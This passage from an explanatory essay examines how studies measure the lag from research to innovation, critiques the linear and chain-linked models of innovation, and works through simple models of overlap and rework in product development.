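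The events for the navy's Mark 56 and 57 mines, by contrast, are spread fairly evenly over time, with no peak at the start of development. The navy put the technology for these mines through an extra phase of advanced development, and production began only after a prototype had worked. The sharpness of the boundary seems to depend partly on how the customer runs the project.

The Minuteman case also bears on whether the object stays the same during a lag. Minuteman I and Minuteman II have the same name and the same job, but about 50 technological advances separate them, compared with only five to seven for the improved howitzer. Two historians who date "the Minuteman missile" from different models are therefore dating rather different machines.

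### What other studies timed

Hindsight and TRACES investigated where innovations came from. Other researchers have measured the lags themselves, and forecasts usually use their figures.

John Enos's *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1962) collected dates for more than forty inventions, some from oil refining and the rest from other industries. Enos measured the lag from the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form to the first commercial application or sale. It averaged about 11 years in refining and about 14 in the other industries.

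The individual lags vary widely around the averages. Freon refrigerants took one year, from 1930 to 1931. The fluorescent lamp took 79, because Enos started with the French physicist Edmond Becquerel in 1859 and ended with the lamps that American companies sold in 1938. Becquerel's glowing tubes hardly seem to be a lamp in "substantially its commercial form". An inventor from the 1920s would be at least as good a choice under Enos's definition, and would cut the lag to little more than a decade. The rule is less precise than it sounds, because applying it requires a judgement about how much of the final product must exist at the date of invention.

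In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large American firms in seven industries about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The firms reported that without recent academic research, they would have developed about 11% of the new products and 9% of the new processes much later or not at all. The average lag from the research to commercial introduction was about seven years.

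Mansfield defined "recent" research as research from within 15 years of the product's introduction, so no lag in his survey could exceed 15 years. If the useful research had been spread evenly over that period, the average lag would have been seven and a half years. His figure is close to this, so it may reflect the cut-off as much as anything about universities and firms. The cut-off was sensible for a survey, because managers can't be expected to know about research from before their time, and Mansfield mainly wanted to know how often recent research mattered. But his survey doesn't support the much stronger claim that academic research takes seven years to reach the market.

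In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Robert Gross and colleagues (2018) measured the time from invention to widespread use for a range of technologies that supply or use energy. They found lags from 20 years to almost 70. The late end date suited their interest in climate change, because a technology such as solar panels cuts few emissions when it is first sold.

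In medicine, people often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. The best-known source is a 2000 paper by the medical researchers Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who estimated that it takes 17 years for 14% of original research to benefit patient care. They added together average delays from separate studies of steps such as publication, inclusion in reviews and textbooks, and use by doctors, rather than following individual pieces of research from start to finish. They therefore had to assume that the steps happen one after another and that averages from one set of research apply to another.

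In their review of medical time lags, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) found that three estimates had each come to 17 years while measuring different parts of the process. The agreement is a coincidence, although it makes the figure look well established. Few of the 23 papers they reviewed were comparable, because researchers had measured different things between different points.

| Study | Start event | End event | Sample | Lag |
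|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, directed research | Scientific event, 1935 or later | Use in a weapon's design | Scientific events behind 20 military systems | Median 9 years |
| Hindsight, undirected research | Scientific event, 1935 or later | Use in a weapon's design | Very few events | 20 years or more for some |
| TRACES | Nonmission research event, no fixed limit | First innovation | Events behind five innovations | At least 20 years for about 70% of events |
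| Enos | Conception in substantially commercial form | First commercial application or sale | More than 40 inventions | Average about 11 years in refining, 14 elsewhere |
| Mansfield | Academic research, at most 15 years old | Commercial introduction | New products and processes of 76 firms | Average about 7 years |
| Gross and colleagues | Invention | Widespread use | A range of energy technologies | 20 to almost 70 years |
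| Balas and Boren | Original research | Use in patient care | Averages from separate studies | 17 years, for 14% of research |

The shortest lag comes from the study with a strict upper limit, and the longest comes from one that measured the lag until widespread use. Industries surely differ in speed, but this table can't show by how much.

A forecaster who adds the rows together as if they were successive stages may count some years twice. Mansfield measured seven years from academic research to a product, and Gross and colleagues measured several decades from invention to wide use. Gross and colleagues' figure therefore includes the years between invention and the first product, and Mansfield's may include them too.

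### Why the end date moves

Kline and Rosenberg blame patent offices and school history books for the belief that an innovation has a precise date. A patent has a date because legal rights depend on who was first. But they distinguish an invention as a legal entity from an invention as an economic one, which may become almost unrecognizable after the patent is granted.

Their best evidence is Enos's 1958 study of four oil-refining processes, mentioned earlier. Thermal cracking and catalytic cracking break heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, polymerization joins small molecules of gas into liquid fuel, and catalytic reforming rearranges molecules to make better petrol. Enos divided the cost savings from each process into an alpha phase, when refiners first introduced it, and a beta phase, when they improved it.

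The beta phase reduced costs by about 4.5% a year on average, compared with 1.5% for the alpha phase. A lag measured to the first commercial plant therefore ends before most of the benefit has arrived.

Costs that fall by 4.5% a year halve in about 15 years. At that rate, a new process would cost half as much as it did at its introduction about 15 years after the first plant, which is longer than the 11 years that Enos found between invention and first use in refining. Moving the end date from first use to the point when the cost has halved would therefore more than double the lag, from 11 years to about 26. This assumes that the average rate applies throughout, which it probably doesn't for any particular process.

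Refining is not an extreme case, since Kline and Rosenberg report that costs fell by a factor of more than five for electric light bulbs and semiconductor components as manufacturers gained experience making them. The date when such a product became important depends on the group of buyers, because different groups could afford it at different prices and therefore at different times.

### One satellite, three lags

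The navigation satellite in Hindsight's sample is a convenient test because its history is short and well documented. It relied on the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency as its source moves towards or away from the receiver. Once the Applied Physics Laboratory could calculate a satellite's orbit from the signal received at a known place, the calculation could be reversed, so that a ship that knew the orbit could calculate its own position.

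| Convention | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific principle to first use | Christian Doppler describes the effect, 1842 | A ship navigates by satellite, September 1963 | 121 years |
| Research event to first use | Work on the orbit calculation begins, October 1957 | A ship navigates by satellite, September 1963 | 6 years |
| Research event to civilian use | Work on the orbit calculation begins, October 1957 | The US government releases the system to civilian ships, July 1967 | Nearly 10 years |

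All three are correct, though the longest is twenty times the shortest. A historian of science could defend the first convention, since the system depends on Doppler's discovery. A defence official would want the second, which is close to what Hindsight measured. Someone interested in shipping would want the third, or a later date, because most merchant ships did not get a receiver in 1967.

The 121-year figure is a poor measure of delay, however, because there were no satellites to apply Doppler's discovery to until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The researchers then started work within weeks. Most of the lag was a wait for rockets, much like the idle years of synthetic rubber. The six-year figure, by contrast, understates the work the system needed, because it leaves out decades of work on rockets and electronics that other people had already done for other reasons.

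### What a consistent rule can support

A fair reply is that any measurement needs a convention. Heights above sea level depend on how one defines sea level, but are still useful for comparing mountains. Even an arbitrary rule for dating technologies should not distort comparisons between them if a researcher applies it to every one.

This is correct but incomplete. Enos's figures suggest that some inventions reached the market far sooner than others, and even a generous allowance for doubtful dates would not close the gap between Freon and the fluorescent lamp. If someone applied his rule to inventions from 1900 and from 1950, a large difference in the average lag would be worth explaining. Morris, Wooding and Grant wanted medical researchers to agree on models, definitions and measures so that this kind of comparison would be possible.

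But the same rule can work differently in different cases. "First commercial sale" is easy to date for a refrigerant, which a company either sells or does not. For software that a firm gives away, changes every month and later charges for, the phrase could refer to several dates. A 15-year cut-off removes few lags in an industry where nearly everything happens within ten years, but many in one where research commonly takes 20, so the comparison will make the slower industry look faster than it is.

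Dating lags by a consistent rule doesn't show what causes the differences between them. Isenson compared a median lag of nine years for directed research with 20 or more for some undirected research, and concluded that the wish to apply research affects how quickly people use it. That may be right, but officials direct research at a problem when they already think a solution is near enough to be worth paying for. Work that starts close to an application will have a shorter lag even if directing it saves no time. Hindsight didn't compare similar problems at a similar distance from use, which would be necessary to tell whether direction helps.

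The average time from conception to first sale can help forecast when an innovation will first be sold, but not when it will be widely used, be supplied cheaply or affect national output.

### Inventions that never arrived

All the lags in the table describe research that somebody eventually used, a problem that better dates would not solve. Isenson wrote that Hindsight would deliberately study only research whose results were known to have been used, and accepted the risk of significant omissions. The rule is understandable because a lag with no end date can't go into an average, but most inventions seem to have no end date. Kline and Rosenberg note that the overwhelming majority of inventions recorded at the US Patent Office never reached the market.

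Suppose that ten inventors each build a working device in the same year. Four of the devices reach the market, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other six never do. A historian who studies only the successes will find an average lag of 12.5 years. Only two of the ten devices were on sale within 12 years, so a new device with the same prospects has a 20% chance of being on sale by then, and a 40% chance of ever being on sale. A forecaster who hears only the average may expect it in about 12 years.

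The date of the study matters too. If the historian had written after 12 years, only the two fastest devices would have counted, and the average lag would have been seven and a half years. Studies of recent technologies can therefore find shorter lags than studies of old ones even if nothing has sped up. A historian can avoid this by starting with all ten inventions and reporting how many had arrived after each number of years. This requires a list made before anyone knows which inventions will succeed, and such lists are rare. The 14% in Balas and Boren's estimate at least indicates that most research drops out along the way, though people who quote the 17 years often leave it out.

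Failed projects can also contribute a lot to successful ones. Navaho was an American missile that never became operational, partly because ballistic missiles overtook it. A study of completed weapons would not measure a lag for it. Yet Isenson reports that Hindsight's teams almost always traced the guidance systems, on-board computers and liquid-fuelled rocket engines of later weapons back to Navaho or beyond it.

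## The chain-linked model and what it changes

In the chain-linked model, an engineer with a problem first draws on existing knowledge, from any project and any year, and asks for new research only if that isn't enough. Unlike a sequence of stages from research to use, the model can therefore account for a failed project, such as Navaho, that contributes to later ones.

Stephen Kline, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, set out the chain-linked model in a 1985 departmental report and then in a 1986 chapter with Nathan Rosenberg. Kline and Rosenberg restrict the model to commercial innovation because they think military innovation works differently. They criticize the linear model, drawn as four boxes with a single arrow from each box to the next. They say that most serious students of innovation already knew this diagram was distorted, but that people kept using it, especially in politics,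 because they had no better one.

### The five paths

The chain-linked diagram has a row of boxes along the bottom, which Kline and Rosenberg call the central chain of innovation. It runs from a potential market to an invention or "analytic design", then to detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and finally distribution and marketing. Research isn't one of the boxes in this row. Analytic design means working out how to rearrange or modify existing components to do a new job, or to do an old one better or more cheaply. Kline and Rosenberg think it starts more innovations than invention does.

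Feedback runs from later steps in the chain to earlier ones. Some loops are short, as when a prototype fails a test and the designers try again. Others are long. Kline and Rosenberg mark one long loop as particularly important, in which users' wants and complaints inform the next round of design. Boeing misjudged the best size and range for its first jet airliner, the 707, but quickly corrected the mistakes. Kline and Rosenberg suggest that these quick corrections may have done more than Boeing's early start to put the 707 ahead of its American rival, the Douglas DC-8.

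Above the chain is a layer of stored knowledge, and above that is research. Both connect to every step of the chain, which gives the model its name. People who get stuck at any step go to stored knowledge first, and turn to research only if that fails. The arrow from research back to the chain is dashed because the research may not produce an answer. The kind of research changes along the chain. At the design step it may look just like academic science. During development it is more often about the whole system, such as whether an aeroplane will be stable with all its new parts working together, and in production it is about how to make the parts more cheaply.

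Occasionally new science leads directly to a radically new product. Kline and Rosenberg's examples are semiconductors, lasers, atom bombs and genetic engineering.

The remaining path runs from industry to science, and consists mostly of instruments. Pasteur needed the microscope and Galileo the telescope. In the 1980s, medical scanners were opening up new areas of medicine, and digital computers were helping physicists to model turbulence. (The chapter's closing list has six paths, since it counts separately the long-range research that supports innovation in general.)

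In the chain-linked model, research has no fixed place in the sequence. For anyone measuring lags, this is the biggest change from the linear model. A company may start a research project when it first sketches a product, when a prototype shakes apart, or when the factory can't make a part cheaply enough. So the date when research ended may come late in a product's history, or there may be no such date.

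### A better carburettor

Kline and Rosenberg illustrate the model with a device for petrol engines. A carburettor mixes fuel with air before the engine burns it. Car owners wanted better mileage and regulators wanted less pollution. An engine can provide both if it runs on a very lean mixture, with little fuel for the amount of air. This requires mixing the fuel and air almost molecule by molecule, which ordinary carburettors don't come close to doing.

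An engineer who takes on this problem first looks for a known device that would do the job and finds none. The engineer then asks knowledgeable colleagues, searches the literature, and finally consults experts on the turbulent flow of fluids. Each of these steps costs much less than research, and each could end the search. It is time to start a research and development project only when they have all failed.

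The inventor M. R. Showalter had recently done this work and patented the result. But the underlying science, a good account of turbulent mixing, did not yet exist. One of the two authors was proposing that the government fund research on it. If it succeeded, designers could improve the device faster and more accurately, though only some years later.

In this case a working device came before the science that would explain it, so a forecaster who thought the science had to be finished first would have expected the device too late. Kline and Rosenberg report that American car companies were strongly resisting the device, so a forecaster who took the patent as a sign that cars would soon have it would also have been misled. They decline to analyse why the companies resisted, but later in the chapter they describe how mass producers divide up their work until no small group can make a major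 change, and how such companies prefer their own experts to outsiders.

It's an odd choice of example, because the innovation wasn't finished. The gains in mileage and cost were still potential, one author had an interest in the research, and the companies may have had good reasons to refuse. By the early 1990s they had replaced carburettors in new cars with electronic fuel injection anyway. The example shows clearly how an engineer gets from a problem to a research project, but it can't show whether feedback from customers improves a product, since no customers had bought one.

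### The case against the linear model

Kline and Rosenberg argue that the central activity in innovation is design, and that research is something designers call on. This is partly true by definition, because nobody can manufacture a thing without some design for it. They also count an invention as a design, which makes it easier to say that innovations start with designs. Holland's research cycle had invention as its third step, so he also agreed that somebody had to come up with the device. They disagree with him about whether research normally has to come first.

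Kline and Rosenberg deny that innovation usually starts with research, and say that most of it relies on what people in the organisation already know. They call it ludicrous to imagine an important innovation based only on this year's and last year's science. That is surely right, but Bush's metaphor of a fund of scientific capital also allows for old knowledge. Their chapter doesn't count how many innovations began with research. Mansfield's survey, five years later, gives them some support, since few of the firms' new products had depended heavily on recent academic research. But all stored knowledge was new once, and much of it came from research. The reliance on existing knowledge therefore counts against the claim that research comes *just before* development, but not against the claim that industry depends on research in the long run.

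Their next premise is that technology often comes before the science that explains it, and their favourite example is the bicycle. They report that a member of the National Academy of Engineering, an expert on dynamics and control, had recently tried and failed to analyse the stability of a bicycle with a rider, and they add that "no acceptable analysis is known". This was probably too strong even in 1986, because the mathematician Francis Whipple had published equations for a bicycle carrying a rigid rider in 1899. Their argument still holds, because manufacturers had already been selling bicycles for decades by then, and people had improved them without his equations.

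Ludwig Prandtl had to invent a method of analysis to solve a practical problem about the flow of air over wings, and it later grew into a branch of mathematics called asymptotic perturbation theory. Thomas Edison despised mathematicians but had to pay one to analyse the parallel circuit for his lighting system. In both cases the demand for new theory came from people trying to build something. A few such cases are enough to refute the strict doctrine that every innovation starts from a scientific discovery, but they can't show how often the doctrine fails, and the chapter's claim that there are many others doesn't help much.

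The last premise is that innovators can't learn without feedback. Engineers don't know enough to get a design right the first time, so they have to build something, see what goes wrong and change it. This is hard to dispute, and a model with no feedback would be wrong about nearly every product. But some projects need much more feedback than others, and Kline and Rosenberg attribute this to how well engineers can use science to predict a new design's behavior. In fields such as mechanics, they can calculate it instead of building. Jet engine designers could not do this for the combustion chamber, and neither could people developing alloys or drugs. They had to use what the chapter calls "guided empiricism", which means making the best available guess, testing it and trying again. Kline and Rosenberg blame this process for much of the cost of developing aircraft.

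The linear model should therefore be least misleading where the science is most predictive, because a design that looks finished on paper is less likely to need revision later.

Learning also continues once a product or machine is in use. The diagram shows this feedback as arrows, but nine years after the chapter appeared, researchers had much better evidence that it existed than of how it worked. *How learning by doing is done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) points out that economists had long attributed falling unit costs to learning by doing but had not studied in detail what kinds of learning were involved. The paper examines 27 problems with novel process equipment.

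Kline and Rosenberg accept that science sometimes comes first. They say such cases are rare but often create whole industries, and that even a laser or a semiconductor device has to be designed and find a market. People usually forecast the effects of technologies that might create an industry, so a rule that holds for most innovations may be a poor guide to the ones they forecast.

High-fructose corn syrup fits the older, linear model. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) describes a 1976 study by Casey, who traced the sweetener through scientific journals and industry data from 1932 to 1972. Casey concluded that it came out of medical research on cell metabolism, not from any attempt to develop a product.

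### False summits

Kline and Rosenberg think radical innovation often has a "false summit" effect, like a climber reaching what looked like the top of a mountain and finding that it was a shoulder hiding higher ground. When a team solves the problem it believed it had to solve, it discovers a second one that it could not see before, and then a third behind that.

Timetables are unreliable because the list of known problems is nearly always too short. Suppose each problem takes a year to solve, and each solution has an even chance of revealing another problem. A team that starts with one known problem should expect to need two years. If it has solved three problems in three years and has just discovered a fourth, it should still expect to need two more. Real projects have better prospects than this, because teams learn which sorts of problem to look for and the supply of problems may run out,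 but the example shows how a team can honestly report every year for a decade that it knows of only one remaining obstacle.

Innovation tends to attract optimists, who underestimate how many problems remain. A detailed early plan also commits money and people to the first concept, which often turns out to be badly wrong. The team may then continue with it because of what it has already spent. For a radical project, Kline and Rosenberg recommend setting goals, a rough schedule and a budget, and delaying expensive commitments. They accept planning everything for a change in the colour of a car's paint, which involves almost no uncertainty.

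Kline and Rosenberg present the false summit as a lesson from experience and give no figures for it. Project Hindsight dated many research events to after the start of development. These events are fairly good independent evidence for the false summit, even though they concern weapons, which Kline and Rosenberg had set aside.

Hidden obstacles are a serious problem for a forecaster who adds up the time each known obstacle will take. They matter less to one who starts from how long similar projects took, because those times already include the delays that hidden obstacles caused. The time it took to develop synthetic rubber, for example, includes the delays from problems nobody foresaw. But this helps only if the sample also includes abandoned projects, and most collections of lags leave them out.

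### Demand, users and use-inspired research

Critics of the linear model had already tried reversing it. In "demand-pull" accounts, customers' needs come first and prompt the research. Chidamber and Kon note that a pure version of either view is a linear model, and that the two differ over whether the process starts with science or the market.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the main studies behind the demand-pull view and found many of their conclusions invalid. The studies defined demand so broadly that it included almost anything a person might want. People have always wanted to fly, for example, so that desire can't explain why somebody built an aeroplane in 1903 and not in 1803. Chidamber and Kon report that Mowery and Rosenberg wanted evidence of a shift in the demand curve, meaning that buyers would now buy more of a product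 at the same price. Mowery and Rosenberg argued that both supply and demand are crucial, and that each camp had studied only one of them.

Mowery and Rosenberg had complained that the idea of market demand was being stretched, but Rosenberg was less careful in 1986. To show how much markets matter, he and Kline cite a tabulation by the management researcher Donald Marquis, in which almost three-quarters of successful innovations began with a perceived market need. Chidamber and Kon give the breakdown from a 1969 study by Marquis and Sumner Myers: the primary factor was the market in 45% of cases, manufacturing in 30% and a technical opportunity in 21%. If both tabulations used the same categories, which seems likely, the total reaches three-quarters only if a factory's problems count as market demand.

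Some evidence that demand drives invention holds up better. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) retested the economist Jacob Schmookler's finding that inventors patent more where investment is higher, and found a weaker but still substantial correlation.

Chidamber and Kon quote John Langrish and colleagues, whose work people often cite in support of demand-pull. In 1972, the team gave one another the same sets of facts about an innovation and asked what its origin was. They disagreed, and concluded that the idea of a "time-lag" between an invention and its use was hazy.

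Rothwell (1994), in *Towards the Fifth-generation Innovation Process*, arranges the various models in a history:

| Generation | Period | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Technology push | 1950s to mid-1960s | From science through engineering to sales |
| Market pull | Mid-1960s to early 1970s | From a market need through development to sales |
| Coupling | Early 1970s to mid-1980s | In sequence, with feedback loops |
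| Integrated | Early 1980s to early 1990s | Departments and suppliers work at the same time |
| Fifth generation | Beginning in the early 1990s | As before, with closer networks and electronic design tools |

The dates describe what managers and officials believed as much as what companies did. Holland had published the technology-push sequence in 1928, long before the period Rothwell gives it. The chain-linked model looks most like Rothwell's coupling generation, which he calls "still essentially a sequential process". If so, the model appeared just as leading companies were moving away from that process. Japanese manufacturers such as Nissan had their research, production engineering and marketing departments work on a new product together, instead of passing it from one to the next.

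Rothwell also treats development time as something a company can shorten by spending more. He cites an estimate that shortening a project by 1% raises its cost by 1% to 2%, or more. Two firms could therefore take different amounts of time over the same step just because one was in a greater hurry, and the average of their times would not be accurate for either.

All these models end with a product going to market. James Fleck, who studied industrial robots, thought that much of the innovation happened afterwards. *Innofusion or Diffusation* (Fleck, 1988) coined the term "innofusion" for the merging of innovation and diffusion. A factory that buys a robot arm still has to combine it with grippers, sensors, software and the rest of the production line, and its engineers may invent something important in the process. Users therefore do some of the designing in Fleck's account, whereas Kline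 and Rosenberg have them send information back to the designers.

Fleck limits this to what he calls configurational technologies, which *Understanding the dynamics of technological configurations* defines as systems whose components people work out how to arrange only when they install them. A refrigerant, for example, is not a configurational technology. For technologies that are configurational, the years between first sale and wide use are partly years of invention, and a forecaster who labels them all "diffusion" will misunderstand what is taking the time. Slow early spread that looks like reluctance among buyers could also be a sign that the product isn't finished.

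Donald Stokes, a political scientist at Princeton, challenged a different part of the linear model, its division between basic and applied research. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes (1997) replaced this division with two separate questions, whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr's work on the atom sought only understanding, and Thomas Edison's work sought only use. Louis Pasteur's work sought both, and Stokes called research of this kind use-inspired basic research. Education Week (2003) quotes Stokes's remark that the mature Pasteur "never did a study that wasn't applied" while he founded a new branch of science.

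Stokes's scheme accounts for a physicist who studies magnetism out of curiosity on a navy contract, a case that Hindsight and TRACES could classify in opposite ways. It is less convincing about Edison, whose lighting system required new mathematics, according to Kline and Rosenberg. The scheme also classifies research by motive, and a motive has no duration or position in a sequence. Stokes therefore gives a good reason to distrust the label "basic research stage" but no replacement for it on a timeline.

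### What the model leaves a forecaster

Kline and Rosenberg rejected the idea that research comes first, but they kept a chain of design, testing, production and marketing. A product needs some design before anyone can make it, and someone must make it before anyone can sell it. The *first* design, the first unit and the first sale therefore come in a fixed order, and each can have a date. But design continues after the first unit, and production engineers may keep changing the product for as long as it sells. We can therefore still measure the lags between first events, but we mostly can't divide innovation into separate periods named after activities.

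The chapter gives no typical length for any step, loop or use of research. Kline and Rosenberg acknowledge that their model is top-level and leaves out many details, and they say there is no single correct formula for innovation. Later work has not supplied these lengths. *How to improve Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model of innovation* (Micaëlli, Forest and colleagues, 2014) redraws the model as a set of building blocks, using the diagram languages of modern engineering, but leaves its account of how innovation unfolds over time unchanged.

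The chain-linked model is also hard to disprove with historical cases, because it fits both products that began with research and products that never needed any. The model's boundary between stored knowledge and new science is also loose. Kline and Rosenberg list the atom bomb among the innovations that new science made possible, but the conference abstract *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant* uses the bomb as its example of existing knowledge put to a new use. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and tested a bomb in 1945, and the model has no rule for how old a discovery must be before it counts as stored.

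Still, some of what Kline and Rosenberg say could turn out to be false. If research on most products stopped before development began, they would be wrong to put research alongside the whole chain. They also say that innovation is far faster and more reliable where science can predict how a design will behave. Comparing development times in different fields could test this, but it would be difficult because the fields also differ in cost, regulation and ambition. They give only the direction of the effect, so a forecaster who accepts it doesn't know whether "far faster" means twice as fast or ten times.

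Kline and Rosenberg say that the speed of turnaround is critical where engineers have to work by trial and error. Turnaround time is how long a team needs to build a version, test it and learn enough to start the next. A forecaster could use this figure and the number of rounds a design is likely to need, but the chapter gives neither.

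## How overlap and feedback change the total time

Kline and Rosenberg called turnaround time critical but put no numbers on it. Researchers who study product development have since built simple models of how overlap and feedback change a project's length. Overlap usually makes the total shorter than the sum of the stages, while feedback from later stages to earlier ones makes it longer. The two are connected because people who start a stage early have to rely on unfinished information and may have to redo some of their work when it changes.

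### Starting early

Suppose that designing a product takes a years and equipping a factory to make it takes b years. The factory work starts o years before the design is finished, and this early start causes rework that delays the finish by r years. The total is the sum of the stages, less the overlap, plus the rework:

T = a + b − o + r

Suppose the design takes four years and the factory three. In sequence, they take seven years. If they overlap by two years and nothing has to be redone, they take five. Now suppose there is an even chance that a late design change forces the company to redo all the factory work from the two overlapped years. The rework then adds either zero or two years, or one on average, so the expected total is six years.

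Half of these projects take five years and half take seven, so none takes the average of six. Seven years is how long the project would have taken if the company had waited. If the only risk is having to redo the overlapped work, r can't exceed o, and starting early can't make the project take longer than waiting would. It can still waste effort, because a company that has to redo the work pays for five years of factory work and benefits from only three.

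Overlap loses time only if r exceeds o, meaning that a late change adds more time than the early start saves. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* gives the example of a mould made exactly to specification, which the toolmaker has to alter or replace if the product's design changes. Suppose that scrapping the old tools and waiting for new ones takes an extra year, so that a late change adds three years instead of two. A project with a late change then takes eight years, one more than a sequential project. If the chance of a late change is even, the average is still only six and a half years, and an early start loses time on average only if that chance is above two-thirds. A company that could not survive an eight-year project might still sensibly wait.

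### When an early start pays

The amount of rework depends on what information the later stage needs and when the earlier stage can supply it. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (1997), by Viswanathan Krishnan, Steven Eppinger and Daniel Whitney, provides a way to judge this and applies it to electronic pagers and car doors. They argued against the common advice to overlap activities as much as possible, warning that careless overlap can raise effort and cost and make the product worse.

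*Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities* (Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann, 2006) describes the framework's two main concepts. "Evolution" is how quickly the earlier activity's information approaches its final form. "Sensitivity" is how much rework a change in that information causes in the later activity.

If a pager's designers settle the shape of the case in the first month and spend the next five on the electronics, the toolmaker can safely start on the mould in the second month. If the shape keeps changing until the sixth month, it may still be worth starting early as long as the case can only get bigger, because a toolmaker can cut a little more steel out of a mould fairly easily, but putting steel back is much harder.

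| Results of the earlier activity | Effect of a change on the later activity | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Settle quickly | Little rework | Pass on preliminary results, and also finalise them early |
| Settle quickly | Much rework | Finalise the results early, then start the later activity |
| Settle slowly | Little rework | Start from preliminary results and revise the work as they change |
| Settle slowly | Much rework | Split the activities into smaller ones, if possible, and look again |

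Bogus and colleagues interviewed 16 design professionals who worked on roads, water treatment plants and building systems. Highway designers sometimes specify larger drainage pipes than they expect to need, so they can proceed before they know the final requirements. They also fix the design criteria for a bridge early, which risks a poorer design and a lot of rework if the criteria prove impossible to meet. Toyota instead developed several possible designs for each component of a new car and gradually narrowed them to a set that fitted together.

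All these methods save time at the risk of higher costs or a poorer design. The length of a lag therefore depends partly on how much of that risk the people involved were willing to accept, and a forecaster can't assume that the next group will accept as much.

Kline and Rosenberg gave a similar warning in 1986, writing that companies can shorten development by working on some steps in parallel, but that this is risky while the final design is still very uncertain. Parallel work is therefore harder to use safely for radical innovations, whose designs stay uncertain for longest.

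Interviews can show what managers do but not how much time it saves. Terwiesch and Loch, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (1999), noted that very few studies of particular industries had confirmed statistically that overlap speeds projects up. They analysed 140 electronics projects and found that overlap helped more when teams resolved uncertainty early, as the framework would predict. But companies choose how much to overlap, and teams that are confident in their designs will probably overlap more, so some of the apparent benefit may come from those projects being easier.

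### Doing it again

Feedback has an equally simple formula. Suppose an attempt at some stage, or group of stages, takes D years, and each attempt has a probability p of ending in a fault that forces the team to do it all again. The team certainly makes one attempt. With probability p it is then back where it started, with the same expected time ahead of it. Writing E for the expected time:

E = D + pE, so E = D / (1 − p)

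Suppose research takes three years and each round of design and testing takes another three, with a 0.4 chance after each round that it has to be repeated. Design and testing are then expected to take 3 / 0.6 = 5 years. The expected total is eight years, compared with six in a plan that lists each stage once.

Six years is still the most likely result. About 60% of such projects finish in six years, 24% in nine and nearly 10% in 12, while the remaining 6% or so take longer. The median is six years and the mean is eight, so forecasters who agree on these probabilities can still give different figures.

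The total also depends on how much work the team has to repeat after a failed test. If the failure shows that the research itself was wrong, the team has to repeat all six years, and the expected total rises to ten years. A record of only the 40% failure rate isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

The total time is particularly hard to forecast when the failure rate is high. If only design and testing repeat, the expected total is 18 years when p is 0.8 and 33 years when it is 0.9. Most new technologies have had only a handful of attempts, which is too few to tell these two rates apart.

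The example of hidden problems in radical innovation used the same formula, with D equal to one year and p equal to one half, because solving each problem had an even chance of revealing another. In both examples, p and the length of each attempt stay the same however often the team has tried. Both assumptions are probably too pessimistic for most projects, because people learn from failures and can usually keep part of what they made. If each repeat took half as long as the attempt before it, design and testing would have an expected length of 3.75 years instead of five, and the total would be 6.75 years, which removes more than half of the expected delay from repeats.

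### When several teams send work to each other

In a real project, work usually goes back along more than one path. Smith and Eppinger's 1995 working paper *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, published in Management Science in 1997, models a group of teams that all work at once and keep creating work for each other.

They start with a table that records which tasks need information from which others. Their small example is the design of a camera. The engineers set the specifications and then choose a concept. After that, they design the lens and then its housing, while also designing the shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism, which depend on each other in a circle. The project takes as long as the specifications and the concept, plus whichever is longer, the lens sequence or the circular group. Ordinary planning methods, such as critical path methods,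 can calculate the length of every part except the circular group, because no ordering of its tasks would let the engineers finish them one at a time with all the information they need.

Smith and Eppinger find the length using a second table, the rework matrix, which they call the work transformation matrix. Each entry is the amount of rework that a unit of work on one task creates for another.

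In an invented example with only two of the tasks, designing the shutter takes four weeks and designing the body takes eight. A full round of work on the shutter forces the body's designers to redo half of their work, and a full round on the body forces the shutter's designers to redo 40% of theirs. Each round of rework then causes a smaller one.

| Round | Shutter work, as a share of the original | Body work, as a share of the original |
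|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 8% | 10% |
| All rounds, including later ones | 175% | 187.5% |

The shutter takes seven weeks of work in total and the body takes 15. If each new round starts only after both teams have finished the last one, the whole job takes 15 weeks, compared with eight for a single round.

In matrix notation, let A be the rework matrix and let the vector u₀ stand for one full round of every task. The work in the next round is Au₀, the work in the round after that is A²u₀, and so on. If these amounts shrink quickly enough, they add up to:

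U = (I − A)⁻¹ u₀

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. This is the earlier formula again, with a matrix of rework in place of the single probability p.

The work converges, meaning that the total is finite, if the largest eigenvalue of A is less than one in size. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the remaining work shrinks or grows each round in the long run. For two tasks, it is the square root of the product of the two rework figures, or about 0.45 in the camera example. The project can therefore finish even if one team creates more work for the other than it does itself, as long as little enough comes back. Smith and Eppinger give a quick test for larger groups. The work converges if every row of the matrix, or every column, adds up to less than one, though it may also converge if the matrix fails this test.

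When the figures are close to one, small increases add a lot of work. If both figures in the camera example were 0.9, each team would do its task ten times. If both were 0.95, each would do it 20 times, and if both were one, the project would never finish. Smith and Eppinger interpret that last case as a specification that nobody can meet, or as designers who refuse to compromise.

The model can also help managers find the source of the trouble. *Advanced Numerical DSM techniques* explains that the eigenvectors (the patterns of work that go with each eigenvalue) identify the tasks that the team will have to redo most often. Smith and Eppinger used them to analyse the design of brake systems at General Motors.

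Brakes suit the model because the company had designed many of them. The calculation assumes that people know all the tasks and the links between them beforehand, and that neither changes during the project. Smith and Eppinger accept that this is less true of a completely new or rapidly changing technology. For such a technology, nobody has a rework matrix to put into the formula. A forecaster can still learn from the model that the total time may depend more on how strongly the tasks affect each other than on how long any one takes.

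### Faster rounds or fewer rounds

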